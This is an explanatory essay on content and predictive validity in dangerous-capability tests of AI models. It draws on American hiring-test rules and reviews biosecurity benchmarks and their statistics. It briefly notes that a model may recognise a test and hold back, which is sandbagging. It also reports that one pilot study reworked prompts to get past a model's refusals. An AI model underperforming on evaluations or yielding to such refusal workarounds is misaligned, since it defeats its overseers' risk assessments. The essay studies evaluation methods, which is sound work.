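# Content validity and predictive validity in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

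## What dangerous-capability tests are, and what makes a test valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests on their own models, mostly before release, and government institutes run them as well. Biological weapons and attacks on computer networks get much of the attention. Several developers have published capability thresholds, levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. Test scores are a large part of the evidence on whether a model has reached one.

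People who write these tests often begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and with what resources. They then do a task analysis, which breaks the activity into the steps, knowledge and skills it requires, and write items (single questions or tasks) for the steps where a model's help might matter. This method lets designers justify each item by naming the part of the hazardous activity it represents. Showing that models with higher scores enable more harm requires separate evidence. Psychologists who design hiring tests have used this distinction for decades, and their terms also apply to AI tests.

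### What each kind of test observes

The simplest format is the question set. A tester gives the model a list of questions, often multiple choice, on a subject such as laboratory virology or software flaws, and compares its answers with a key. The tester observes only the share of correct answers. With four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a score means little unless it is compared with that baseline. It also helps to know how human experts do on the same questions. Question sets are cheap and quick to repeat, which explains much of their popularity.

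In an agent task, the tester gives the model a goal and tools, such as a command line or a program that runs code, and lets it work until it succeeds or uses up its budget. A common cybersecurity version hides a string of characters inside a deliberately flawed system. If the model reports the string, it has broken in, unless it found a shortcut. The tester observes only whether one model finished one task with one set of tools and one budget, and different tools might have produced a different result. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and training, to draw out the best a model can do. If they made little effort, a failed task is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

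Cyber ranges are simulated networks that extend this from one machine to many. The designer connects computers to resemble a company's network, and the model has to get from an entry point to a target deep inside. Testers can record how far the model gets as well as whether it reaches the target. How closely the exercise resembles a real intrusion depends on whether the designer includes features such as working defences, staff who notice odd traffic, and the clutter of an ordinary office network.

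In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, then compare how the two groups do. The difference is the uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with existing tools. Researchers may not ask volunteers to carry out the dangerous task itself, so they substitute a proxy task, a safe one that calls for similar skills. These trials are slow and expensive, but they are the only format here in which researchers directly observe what a person gains from the model.

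### From a score to harm

None of these tests measures harm directly, so evaluators have to infer the model's wider ability from its item scores, then what an actor would achieve with the model, and then the resulting harm in the world.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 virology questions correctly. A tester who concludes that the model is good at solving virology problems is generalizing from those 100 questions to problems that weren't on the test. That conclusion may be wrong if the answers were in the model's training data, or if the questions test recall but the work requires diagnosis.

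A further claim is that a person with particular skills and a particular budget gets further with this model than with a search engine and a textbook. A very able model may still give such a person little help if they cannot tell good advice from bad, or if they lack manual skill or access to materials. Whether one person's success at some stage leads to actual harm depends on the remaining stages, how many people would try, and what defenders and the authorities do in the meantime.

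Scores can also make a model look safer than it is. A model will score below its ability if its testers put little effort into eliciting its capabilities, and it may do so if it recognises the test and holds back.

Tests also start at different points in the chain of inferences. A question set starts at the beginning. An uplift trial directly measures what an actor achieves, so it needs no inference from the model's ability to its usefulness, but it adds two others, from volunteers to attackers and from the proxy task to the real one. When a model attacks a simulated network on its own, the model is also the actor, so the chain is one inference shorter.

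### Validity in a typing test

An office that hires typists gives each applicant ten minutes to copy a document and counts the correct words per minute. The manager might give several different reasons for trusting the result.

One is that the test is a sample of the job. The manager watches the typists for a week, sees that they copy letters, fill in forms and set out tables of figures, and draws the test material from all three in roughly the same proportions. This is an argument from content validity, the degree to which a test's items are relevant to, and representative of, the activity they stand for. A test made up only of letters would be relevant, but it would not be representative if tables take half the working day. The manager needs no data on how any applicant performed once hired, because the evidence comes entirely from comparing the test with the job.

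Or the manager might point out that the scores track results. This requires a criterion, which is the outcome outside the test that scores should predict, such as error-free pages per day. In a concurrent study, the manager tests current typists and compares their scores with their present output. In a predictive study, the manager tests applicants, hires without looking at the scores, and compares the scores with the new typists' output six months later. Both studies yield evidence of criterion-related validity. Researchers usually summarize this evidence with the validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the criterion. It is 1 when output rises in a perfect straight line with the scores, and 0 when there is no linear relationship between them.

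The concurrent study is quicker, but current staff have had practice that applicants lack, and the worst typists may already have left. A manager choosing between applicants wants predictive validity, which is how well scores predict a criterion measured later.

Now suppose the manager drops the typing and instead times applicants as they fit pegs into a board, on the theory that good typists have nimble fingers. Fitting pegs doesn't resemble the job, so comparing the two tasks can't show whether the test is valid. The manager has to show that the time reflects dexterity, perhaps because it agrees with other dexterity tests and doesn't just reflect good eyesight. The degree to which a score reflects the ability the tester claims to measure is called construct validity. The manager also has to show that dexterity matters for typing.

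These properties can come apart. A typing test copied faithfully from the job will predict very little if every applicant types well enough and output really depends on who turns up on Mondays. The pegboard, for all its strangeness, might predict output rather well. (How often resemblance to the task brings better prediction is something personnel psychologists still argue about.)

For AI tests, each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the chain:

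| Inference | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| From the item score to the model's wider ability | Construct evidence, together with content evidence on whether the items cover the hazardous activity |
| From the model's ability to what an actor achieves | Criterion-related evidence, concurrent or predictive |
| From what an actor achieves to harm in the world | Mostly evidence from outside the test: threat models, records of past incidents, estimates of how many people would try |

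A task analysis supplies content evidence, which supports the early part of the chain. It can show that the test items sample the hazardous activity well, but it doesn't include observations of what people achieve with the model.

### The American rules on job tests

American employment law turned these ideas into rules. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, and an employer whose test screens out one group more than another has to show that the test is job-related. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, set out how to show this in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which are in the Code of Federal Regulations.

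An employer normally has to validate a test that has "adverse impact", which the agencies generally infer when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 60% of men and 40% of women pass, women pass at only two-thirds of the men's rate. The employer may use a content, criterion-related or construct study to validate the test. Almost any of these studies has to start with an analysis of the job, but an employer who uses a plain criterion such as production rate or absenteeism can skip the full analysis by showing why that criterion matters.

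In a criterion-related study, the employer must show a statistical relation between test scores and job performance. The agencies generally look for significance at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a relation no more than one time in twenty. They set no minimum correlation because the adequate level depends on the situation, but they say they will closely examine a test that has a large adverse impact and is supported only by a weak correlation in a very large sample. Several other conditions help keep employers from misleading themselves. Test scores must not influence the supervisors whose ratings serve as the criterion. The people in the study should resemble the people who normally apply. An employer who tries many tests and reports the few that worked should check those tests on a new sample, because some will have worked by luck.

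In a content study, the employer must show that the test is a representative sample of the job's important behaviour or of its products, but doesn't need to show a correlation. A test meant to sample the work should also resemble it in setting, manner, level and complexity. The less it resembles the work, the more the employer needs another kind of evidence. An employer who wants to rank candidates, rather than pass or fail them, must also show that higher scores probably mean better performance.

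Section 14C, which governs content studies, also has a limit that bears directly on AI. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer cannot rely solely or primarily on content validity for a test that rests on "inferences about mental processes". The agencies give intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership and spatial ability as examples. Knowledge, skills and abilities can still qualify, but only if the employer defines them through observable work, samples them representatively, and shows that the job's important tasks require them. A test of typing speed easily meets these conditions, but a test of "clerical aptitude" does not, however sensible its questions look. The employer needs other evidence for such a trait, and the agencies warn that construct validation is "an extensive and arduous effort" that involves a series of studies, including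 criterion-related ones.

The Guidelines are now losing their official standing. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's version conflicts with both Title VII and the Constitution. It objected in part to the legal burden that validation places on employers. It counted 34 essential documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argued that Title VII requires only a reasonable way of serving a valid interest. The opinion repeats the definitions of the three kinds of validity in a footnote without disputing them.

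Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management, or OPM (2026), removed references to the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules but still requires hiring practices to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The Department of Labor withdrew its copy of the Guidelines, effective 26 October, in *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026).

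That left the EEOC's copy, which matters most to private employers. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts for review, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, so the text would stay in force through the end of 2026. Rescission would not remove the duty to show job-relatedness, which comes from Title VII itself, according to the National Law Review. The profession's own standards for validating tests would also remain.

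### Where the analogy with hiring holds, and where it breaks

The Guidelines never governed tests of AI models, so their legal status doesn't directly affect those tests. But their reasoning carries over. The hazardous activity corresponds to the job, the task analysis to the job analysis, and the capability threshold, roughly, to the pass mark.

Applied to AI tests, section 14C suggests that a question set could rest on content evidence if it covers a defined body of knowledge that the hazardous activity demonstrably requires. A test of "scientific reasoning" or "planning" would need mostly or entirely other kinds of evidence. An employer may also rely on a content study of a single critical behaviour without sampling the whole job, which gives some support to designers who test one bottleneck step in a longer process. The stricter rule for ranking suggests that a content study alone does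 not justify calling a model that scored 75% more dangerous than one that scored 65%.

The parallel with job testing is weaker when it comes to the applicant. The typist who takes the test also does the work, but in an AI test the "applicant" may be a model working alone or a person using one. In the second case the test measures the pair's performance, and an expert and a beginner will get different results from the same model. A typist who lacks a skill the job requires cannot do the job, but if a model lacks some necessary knowledge, its user may already have it. A model's failure on a prerequisite therefore doesn't always show that the pair can't carry out the activity. Passing shows even less, because the activity has other requirements. Job applicants can also generally be relied on to try, while a model that recognises a test may not.

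Sample size is another problem. With 100 typists, a correlation of about 0.2 is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but with five models it would have to be about 0.88. Only a handful of developers make the most capable models, and successive models from one developer are closely related, so even twenty models would provide less independent information than twenty typists. Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two scores rise together, whether or not they are otherwise related. The Guidelines set no fixed expiry date for a validity study. How long one remains current depends on changes in the job and the labour market, whereas in AI the models, which take the place of the applicants, also change within months.

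Dangerous-capability tests differ most from employment tests in that no one may run the equivalent predictive study. An office can check a typing test by hiring some of the people who took it and counting the pages they type. To check a dangerous-capability test the same way, researchers would have to give models to would-be attackers and count the attacks. The agencies did allow for cases where an employer cannot run a study. Employers don't have to hire people merely to make one feasible, but those who cannot run one must still use procedures "as job related as possible". That fallback relies on resemblance to the job, much as dangerous-capability testing does now. However, an office that trusts a bad typing test finds out within weeks from the typists' work, while a developer who trusts a bad test of biological capability may not find out until someone has used the model to do harm. Cyber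 testing is somewhat better placed, since criminals attack real networks all the time and investigators keep records of what they find.

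## The first view: build test items from the hazardous task

On the first view, the designer of a dangerous-capability test should analyse the hazardous task and derive the test items from that analysis. Supporters treat the scores as evidence of risk because the items represent the task, which is an argument from content validity. They have a practical motive, since nobody can check a biological test by counting attacks, but the method also has advantages that would remain if better evidence became available.

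### The case for starting from the task

A model can do well on biology exams by answering questions that no attacker would need to ask. A designer who starts from the hazardous task has to name the step that each question relates to, which excludes most of those questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a sample paragraph that links a test to a step in this way. The paragraph describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people. It then presents a test of laboratory troubleshooting as a way to check whether a model could help them overcome that barrier. Because the assumption is stated, a reader who thinks that something else stops novices, such as a lack of money, can see exactly what to dispute.

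In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that tests written without such an analysis can mislead. The closest earlier work they discuss is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released by Nathaniel Li and colleagues in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions meant as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity. Ackerman and colleagues object that such large collections scatter their questions across topics. A model might fail 75% of the questions and still get right the 25% that together explain how to complete one dangerous task. Many questions may also depend on the same underlying skill, so one improvement in a model counts ten or twenty times.

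They also criticize WMDP's coverage. They think it concentrates on sophisticated attackers, although people with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and stand to gain more from a model's help. A biology test also leaves out the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police.

WMDP scores also poorly predicted how much the models of the time helped people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, answered 60–75% of the questions correctly, while early studies of a range of models found no significant advantage over using the internet alone. The report points out that attackers face open-ended problems without a list of answers to choose from. A defender of the first view can accept these findings and reply that WMDP was a weak sample of the task.

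Finally, a test organised by step can show which steps a model helps with. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that if models helped with weaponization but not with acquisition, evaluators could concentrate on weaponization. If a new technology changed one route to a weapon, evaluators would need new items only for that route.

### From ten experts to 1,010 prompts

Ackerman and his colleagues at Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group built their framework to put these ideas into practice. They limited it to bacterial weapons as a trial.

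They first drafted an outline of how such an attack develops, based on earlier literature and their own experience. They then asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the White House science office and a medical school. The revised outline has nine categories and 27 narrower elements. The team calls it a schema rather than a chain because attackers can take different routes and may have to return to an earlier stage.

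The same ten experts then listed what an attacker would need to do, or would benefit from doing, within each element. The team asked them to skip anything that applied equally to other kinds of terrorism and to choose tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years. After merging duplicates, the team had 117 tasks. The experts marked each task as essential or preferred and noted whether it applied to every agent, objective and route. They also guessed how much an AI model might help with it, on a scale from "none" to "extensive".

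Next, seven experts and eight non-experts wrote queries, the questions an attacker might ask while working on a task. The non-experts imitated attackers with little technical background. At least three people, including one expert, worked on each task, and five worked on each task where the team expected AI to help extensively. They wrote 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. Researchers removed queries that people could easily answer without an AI tool, merged equivalent ones, and set aside questions about terrorism in general. The remaining 1,361 were distributed as follows.

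| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |

Acquisition and production account for 40% of the queries and 38% of the tasks, so the queries roughly match the task list. It is harder to say whether the task list matches the real activity. The manager in the typing example could watch the typists, but Ackerman and colleagues couldn't observe attackers at work. They also don't estimate how much each category contributes to the danger, so a critic who thinks production deserves half the items can see the proportions in their table but has no data to settle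 the question.

To turn a query into a test item, a tester needs the exact words to give the model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, existing benchmarks and red teaming, in which participants act as attackers. They removed duplicates, screened the prompts for what they call "uplift diagnosticity", and checked their quality. The remaining 1,010 prompts, roughly one in seven, form the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3.

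### What the screen for uplift establishes

A prompt passes the diagnosticity screen if someone using traditional search tools can't easily answer it. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists four reasons for keeping a prompt: the information may not be on the web, the question needs more analysis than a simple search provides, finding all the material could take hours, or the search gave a wrong answer. The argument is that if a model answers such a prompt accurately and in detail, it gives its user something a search engine wouldn't have.

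This improves on an ordinary question set, where a model can score well by repeating what anyone could look up. But "uplift" has a narrower meaning here than in an uplift trial. Ackerman and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model outperforms another information tool on a set of tasks, whereas researchers in a trial compare people, who may be unable to use a correct answer.

The screen may also miss how much a beginner could gain from a model that answers a hundred easy questions in the right order, even if a search engine could answer each one. The team recognises much faster searching as a form of uplift, but the hours-of-searching criterion accounts for time saved only on a single question, not over a long series of easy ones. Dropping the easy questions also narrows the test from the attack process as the experts saw it to the parts that are hard to look up. That probably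 makes each item more relevant to what AI adds, but makes the whole set less representative of the task.

Many benchmarks replace notorious pathogens with safer stand-ins to avoid spreading dangerous information. B3 names the real bacteria because the team put representativeness ahead of caution. There is less open information on laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a harmless species, but more on the pathogen's history as a weapon, so a model's knowledge of a harmless species might be a poor guide to its knowledge of a dangerous one. The team reduced the hazard by supplying no answer key, which means that experts have to grade every response.

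### The pilot on one model

Ackerman and colleagues tried B3 on a single open model. They withheld its name because publicising how rarely it refused could itself be hazardous. To get as many answers as possible to grade, they reworked the prompts to get past refusals, and the model refused about 8.1% of them. Fifteen experts then rated the 942 usable answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how readily a user would accept them, and how hazardous they would be if made public.

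The team set two thresholds on the ten-point scales for accuracy, completeness and hazard, 6 for a cautious evaluator and 8 for a more tolerant one. An answer scores 6 for completeness if it covers most of the steps but omits several, and 6 for hazard if it raises some uncertain security concerns. At the cautious threshold, 87.7% of answers were accurate enough to cause concern, 42.3% were complete enough, and 17.8% were hazardous enough. Only 10.0% met the cautious threshold on all three measures, and 1.0% met the tolerant threshold on all three. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and graded it B+ overall by the cautious standard and A− by the tolerant one.

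Those grades depend on judgments about where to set the cutoffs. The team suggests that developers could hold back a model if its grade fell to C or lower, but it has no outcome data showing that a C model enables more attacks than a B model. The 1978 rules on job tests required stronger evidence than this from employers who ranked candidates.

The pilot also gives only modest support to the claim that task-based tests reveal where a model helps. The share of answers whose combined risk score passed the cautious threshold ranged from 3.4% for operational security to 19.4% for target selection, but the team judged the categories broadly similar and recommended stronger safeguards for all of them. The smaller categories have too few answers to support finer distinctions. For example, the percentages for attack enhancement are all consistent with a group of 18 answers, in which one answer changes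 the result by 5.6 points.

Some of the published figures conflict. One measure counts answers that are either hazardous enough or both accurate and complete enough. By the cautious standard, the paper gives 47.6% for the whole set but between 75.9% and 94.4% for the nine categories. The overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The category figures equal or slightly exceed those for accuracy alone, so they may include every answer that was hazardous enough, accurate enough or complete enough.

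The formula for the combined risk score has a similar problem. As printed, it multiplies a hazard term by a term for accuracy and completeness, which would give about 300 for the pilot's average ratings before adjustments. The team probably added the two terms instead, since that gives about 35, which is close to the reported average of 33 and fits the thresholds of 55 and 70. With addition, an accurate and complete answer can cross the cautious threshold even if the graders thought it almost certainly safe.

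### What the experts validated

Ackerman and colleagues write that the ten experts "contributed to and validated the schema". The validation they describe is expert review, meant to make the schema consistent with current academic understanding and to cover both the technical and the operational side of an attack. The reviewers had also helped to shape the schema, and the paper reports no second panel. Other specialists could repeat the review, but the team restricts the detailed task list to vetted users because it might serve as a blueprint. This precaution is sensible, but it means most readers have to take the claim of broad coverage partly on trust.

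Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no participant or researcher has ever developed, planned or carried out a biological attack, so the schema rests on past cases and deduction. Experts who analyse a job for a hiring test, by contrast, have usually done or supervised it. Ackerman and colleagues argue that their experts have assessed real threats for governments or studied past programmes, and probably understand the subject better than most attackers would. But they concede that attackers may have a stronger motive to find a route nobody has thought of. They consider a benchmark insufficient by itself and want evaluators to combine it with methods such as red teaming.

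Personnel psychologists have a simple way to express how far a panel agrees about an item. The content validity ratio, devised by the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe, is

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts on the panel and n is the number who call the item essential. If 8 of 10 do so, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6. It is 1 if they all do, 0 if they split evenly, and −1 if none of them does.

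A small panel can reach a fairly high ratio by chance. If ten experts each labeled a task by tossing a coin, at least eight would label it "essential" about 5.5% of the time. On a list of 117 tasks, about six would reach a ratio of 0.6 or more. The experts in the biothreat project labeled tasks as essential or preferred, which is close to the information needed to calculate the ratio, but the paper doesn't report how many experts chose each label for each task.

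Even experts who agree perfectly may share the same blind spots if they have read the same histories. They can rate only the tasks on the list, so the ratio can't reveal a missing one. A task may also be essential to an attack even though a model's help with it makes no difference, perhaps because every attacker can already do it. Above all, the panel has no data on what people achieve with models that score high or low.

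Agreement can be misleading in grading as well. In *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts grade transcripts for how well a model resisted manipulation and how usable its harmful answers were. The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model graded the same material in roughly the experts' order, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the automatic grader only to rank models. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

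### Other starting points

Analysts divide biological misuse differently. A review of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), quotes one developer whose tests follow five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Ackerman's team has nine categories, including several that have little to do with biology. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls the team's framework an important step but faults it for staying close to individual tasks, with no explicit scale for how serious a request is and no model of the whole life cycle of misuse. This is a call for better task analysis, so it remains within the first view. But the choice of analysis determines which items a test contains, and content evidence gives no simple way to choose between two careful analyses.

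*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) draws eight categories of risk from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, American executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Two computational biologists then led the design of scenarios, with help from language models. The benchmark gives models specialised biological design tools and tries to measure how much the tools increase the risk, which a test of recall would miss. It also aims to check results in ways that are cheap, safe and easy to repeat.

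Official documents are good evidence that a category of risk matters to governments, but they are less useful for establishing what an attacker would do, in what order, and where the attempt would fail. The designers say they aim to measure accurately whether a model can execute real threats. Deriving the categories from treaties and regulations can make the scenarios relevant to that aim, but the accuracy of the measurement needs separate evidence.

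Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, start from a pathway to harm. They set out seven principles for biosecurity tests of AI agents, meaning models that can use tools. The tests should:

- measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, without spreading dangerous information;
- let the model use tools, as it would in practice;
- sample varied tasks;
- choose tasks that together follow a pathway to harm;
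- score results objectively, preferably by having software check what the model produced;
- run quickly enough to keep up with new models;
- include a precisely described human baseline.

Their benchmark has three tasks, each a step on the same pathway, and they say these don't cover every step. Models did well on the two tasks with well-documented procedures and less well on the one with no published method, although several models refused most or all of that task. In its post *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the result as AI widening access to "certain technical steps", which is the kind of finding supporters of the first view hope for.

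B3 and ABC-Bench each lack a different part of content validity. B3 covers many steps of a long process, but the model only writes answers, and experts judge whether someone could act on them. In ABC-Bench the model produces a finished design or a working program, which is closer to the real work in setting and manner, but three tasks can't represent the whole pathway. A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between adding steps and making each step more realistic.

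### When most items come from a few classes

A taxonomy with many classes doesn't guarantee a balanced test. FUSE is a good example, partly because its taxonomy marks the classes that its items don't cover. Two of the eighteen classes contain 3,469 of its 3,773 knowledge items (92%), which leaves 304 for the other sixteen.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in the two large classes and none of the others. It would score 83% on the whole set, but only 10% if each class counted equally. Neither score is justified without evidence of how much each class matters to the hazardous activity, but a reader who sees only the 83% would probably assume the model has a broad command of the subject.

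Jin and colleagues score knowledge with item response theory instead of a raw percentage. This statistical method estimates ability from how a model does on items of known difficulty. It makes comparisons fairer when some questions are much harder than others, and it gives an error margin for each estimate. However, neither the method nor its error margin can account for missing items. The margin covers only uncertainty about performance on items like those in the bank, so thousands of similar questions can produce a very precise estimate of a narrow ability.

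Jin and colleagues present FUSE as a framework in which others can use their own items, and they ask readers to judge it by how comparable its results are. They divide misuse into three parts: the model has hazardous knowledge, the user gets past its refusals, and the model produces something usable. They report these as a profile, with no combined total. Among twelve commercial models, the correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so a model's rank on one didn't reliably predict its rank on another. They state that the profile doesn't measure real-world harm, and they exclude physical execution and long independent work by a model.

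### When an average hides the weakest step

Even with balanced coverage, the way an evaluator combines the results can change the conclusion. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that each answer 100 biosecurity questions, divided into ten groups of ten. The first model gets 40 right and the second gets 50, so the second looks more dangerous. But the first gets four right in every group, while the second gets all ten right in five groups and none in the other five. They ask which model is the greater risk but don't answer.

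In their example the groups stand for different measures of risk, such as accuracy and potential damage, but the arithmetic is the same if the groups are steps in an attack. The first model gives partial help at every step, while the second gives no help at half of them. If every step is necessary, the first model may be more dangerous when a beginner uses it, despite its lower total. An attacker who already knew how to do the five steps the second model doesn't help with would prefer the second.

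The problem is easier to see with success rates. Suppose an activity has five necessary steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 20% of the time. The average is 0.76. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

An evaluator who reported only the average would make the model look far more capable of the whole activity than it is. The average can also understate a dangerous improvement. If the next model raises the weak step from 0.2 to 0.4, the average moves only from 0.76 to 0.80, but the chance of finishing doubles to 0.26. Raising one of the strong steps from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase the chance of finishing to only about 0.15.

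Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent. If the same difficult cases cause failures at several steps, the true chance of finishing could be as high as 0.2, the rate for the weakest step. It could also be zero, if the few successes at the weak step always came with a failure at another step. Multiplying also assumes one attempt at each step, but attackers can sometimes try again. With five independent attempts at the weak step, and a way to tell when one has worked, the chance of passing it rises from 0.2 to 0.67 and the chance of finishing rises to 0.44. The calculation also assumes a single route, while Ackerman's team found that attackers have several.

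A good task analysis provides some of the information needed to combine steps properly. The biothreat team's experts recorded which tasks are essential and which depend on a particular route, and an evaluator could use those labels to work out where a failure would stop an attack. In the pilot, however, the team reported percentages of answers above a threshold and converted them into letter grades. Liu and colleagues propose using scores on individual steps to estimate success along a whole pathway, but their three tasks don't cover all of it.

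An evaluator who tests a person working with a model also has to know what the person can already do. In the five-step example, a beginner using the model has a 0.13 chance of finishing, while an attacker who can always manage the weak step unaided has a 0.66 chance with the same model, even though the model's item scores are identical in both cases.

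## The second view: show that scores predict outcomes

In the five-step example, the chance of success varied widely depending on who used the model, even though the item scores were identical. Because of cases like this, people who hold the second view don't think risk should be inferred from items alone, however well the designer chose them. They want evidence that models with higher scores lead to more of some outcome outside the test, such as volunteers completing a laboratory task.

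### The case for requiring prediction

Every task analysis contains assumptions about what stops people from causing harm, and the analysts can be wrong without any sign of it in the test. If they believe novices fail for lack of troubleshooting advice, they will write troubleshooting items, and newer models will probably score higher on them. But if novices really fail because they are clumsy or give up, the higher scores mean little. Someone has to watch novices at work to find out why they fail.

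A content study also cannot show how large a risk is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, says that designers rarely specify what real-world quantity a score approximates, or whether a gap between two scores corresponds to a proportional change in risk. It concludes, "Without calibration against field outcomes, such numbers fail to track real-world harm."

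Improving the items may not help either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) studied four well-known tests of commonsense reasoning that researchers had revised to remove flaws or reduce reliance on wording (Gevers and Daelemans had worked on one of the revisions). They gave 23 models the old and new versions, along with eight other tasks that call for unstated everyday knowledge. The revised tests weren't reliably better than the originals at predicting performance on those tasks. Scores on one original test had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on a task about characters' mistaken beliefs, but for a paraphrased version the correlation was 0.35. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that a claim about broader ability "requires evidence of criterion validity", and that designers who revise a benchmark should meet the same standard.

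Their subject was commonsense, but researchers who work on risk make similar demands. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, write that "benchmarks alone poorly predict downstream impacts". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called for regular randomised trials "to validate benchmarks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort into fixing it before they could use it in a real project.

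Most of these writers would keep content evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats content, criterion-related and construct evidence as parts of one case for a test. METR's post describes trial results as perhaps "first among equals" and advises policymakers to look at other evidence too. Supporters of the second view disagree with the first about order. They accept a well-chosen set of items as a reason to investigate a test, but they want to see a successful prediction before anyone uses its scores to say how dangerous a model is.

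### How to judge a prediction

The validity coefficient, or correlation with the criterion, is the usual starting point. Suppose researchers have test scores for 12 models and have measured how much each model helps volunteers with a safe laboratory task. The correlation is 0.6, which personnel psychologists would consider very good. To see how precise it is, the researchers can use Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate:

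z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.6/0.4) ≈ 0.693

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 1/3 for 12 models. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.693 ± 1.96/3, or 0.040 to 1.346, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.87. So the test might predict uplift very well or hardly at all. The researchers would need about 190 independent models to narrow the interval to 0.5–0.68.

Noise in the measurements makes a true relationship look weaker. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models, so a perfectly repeatable measure has a reliability of 1. Test scores can be quite reliable, say 0.9, because a model can answer hundreds of questions. A trial with a few dozen volunteers gives a much rougher measure of uplift, say 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.7, the researchers should expect to observe

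0.7 × √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.47 has an interval from about −0.14 to 0.82, so a strong relationship would fail an ordinary significance test. Researchers can divide by the same square root to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is accurate only if the reliabilities they use are accurate. If the trial's reliability were 0.8, the corrected figure would be 0.55 instead of 0.7. A developer who wants to know how well the test works in practice should correct only for noise in the outcome, because the test scores they use will still contain noise. This correction gives 0.66 here.

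A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose a formula predicts that three models will multiply volunteers' success by 3, 4 and 5, and the true figures are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is too high by 2, and the formula would raise a false alarm about the first model, which gives no help. Predictions are calibrated if they match the observed results on average across the range. For example, models predicted to double success should roughly double it on average. Calibration matters more than ranking when a developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

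Statisticians often use R² to measure the accuracy of predictions for cases they didn't use to build the formula. It compares the squared errors with those from guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average gives 0. The badly calibrated formula above gives −5, despite its perfect correlation.

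Psychologists call what a test adds to a general capability score its incremental validity. Suppose a biology test and a general index each correlate 0.8 with uplift and 0.95 with each other. The general index alone explains 64% of the variation in uplift, and adding the biology test raises this to only 66%. The biology test predicts uplift, but a developer could get nearly the same forecast without it. It might still be useful when a developer has trained a model specially on biology, or removed biology from its training data, since a general index could then mislead.

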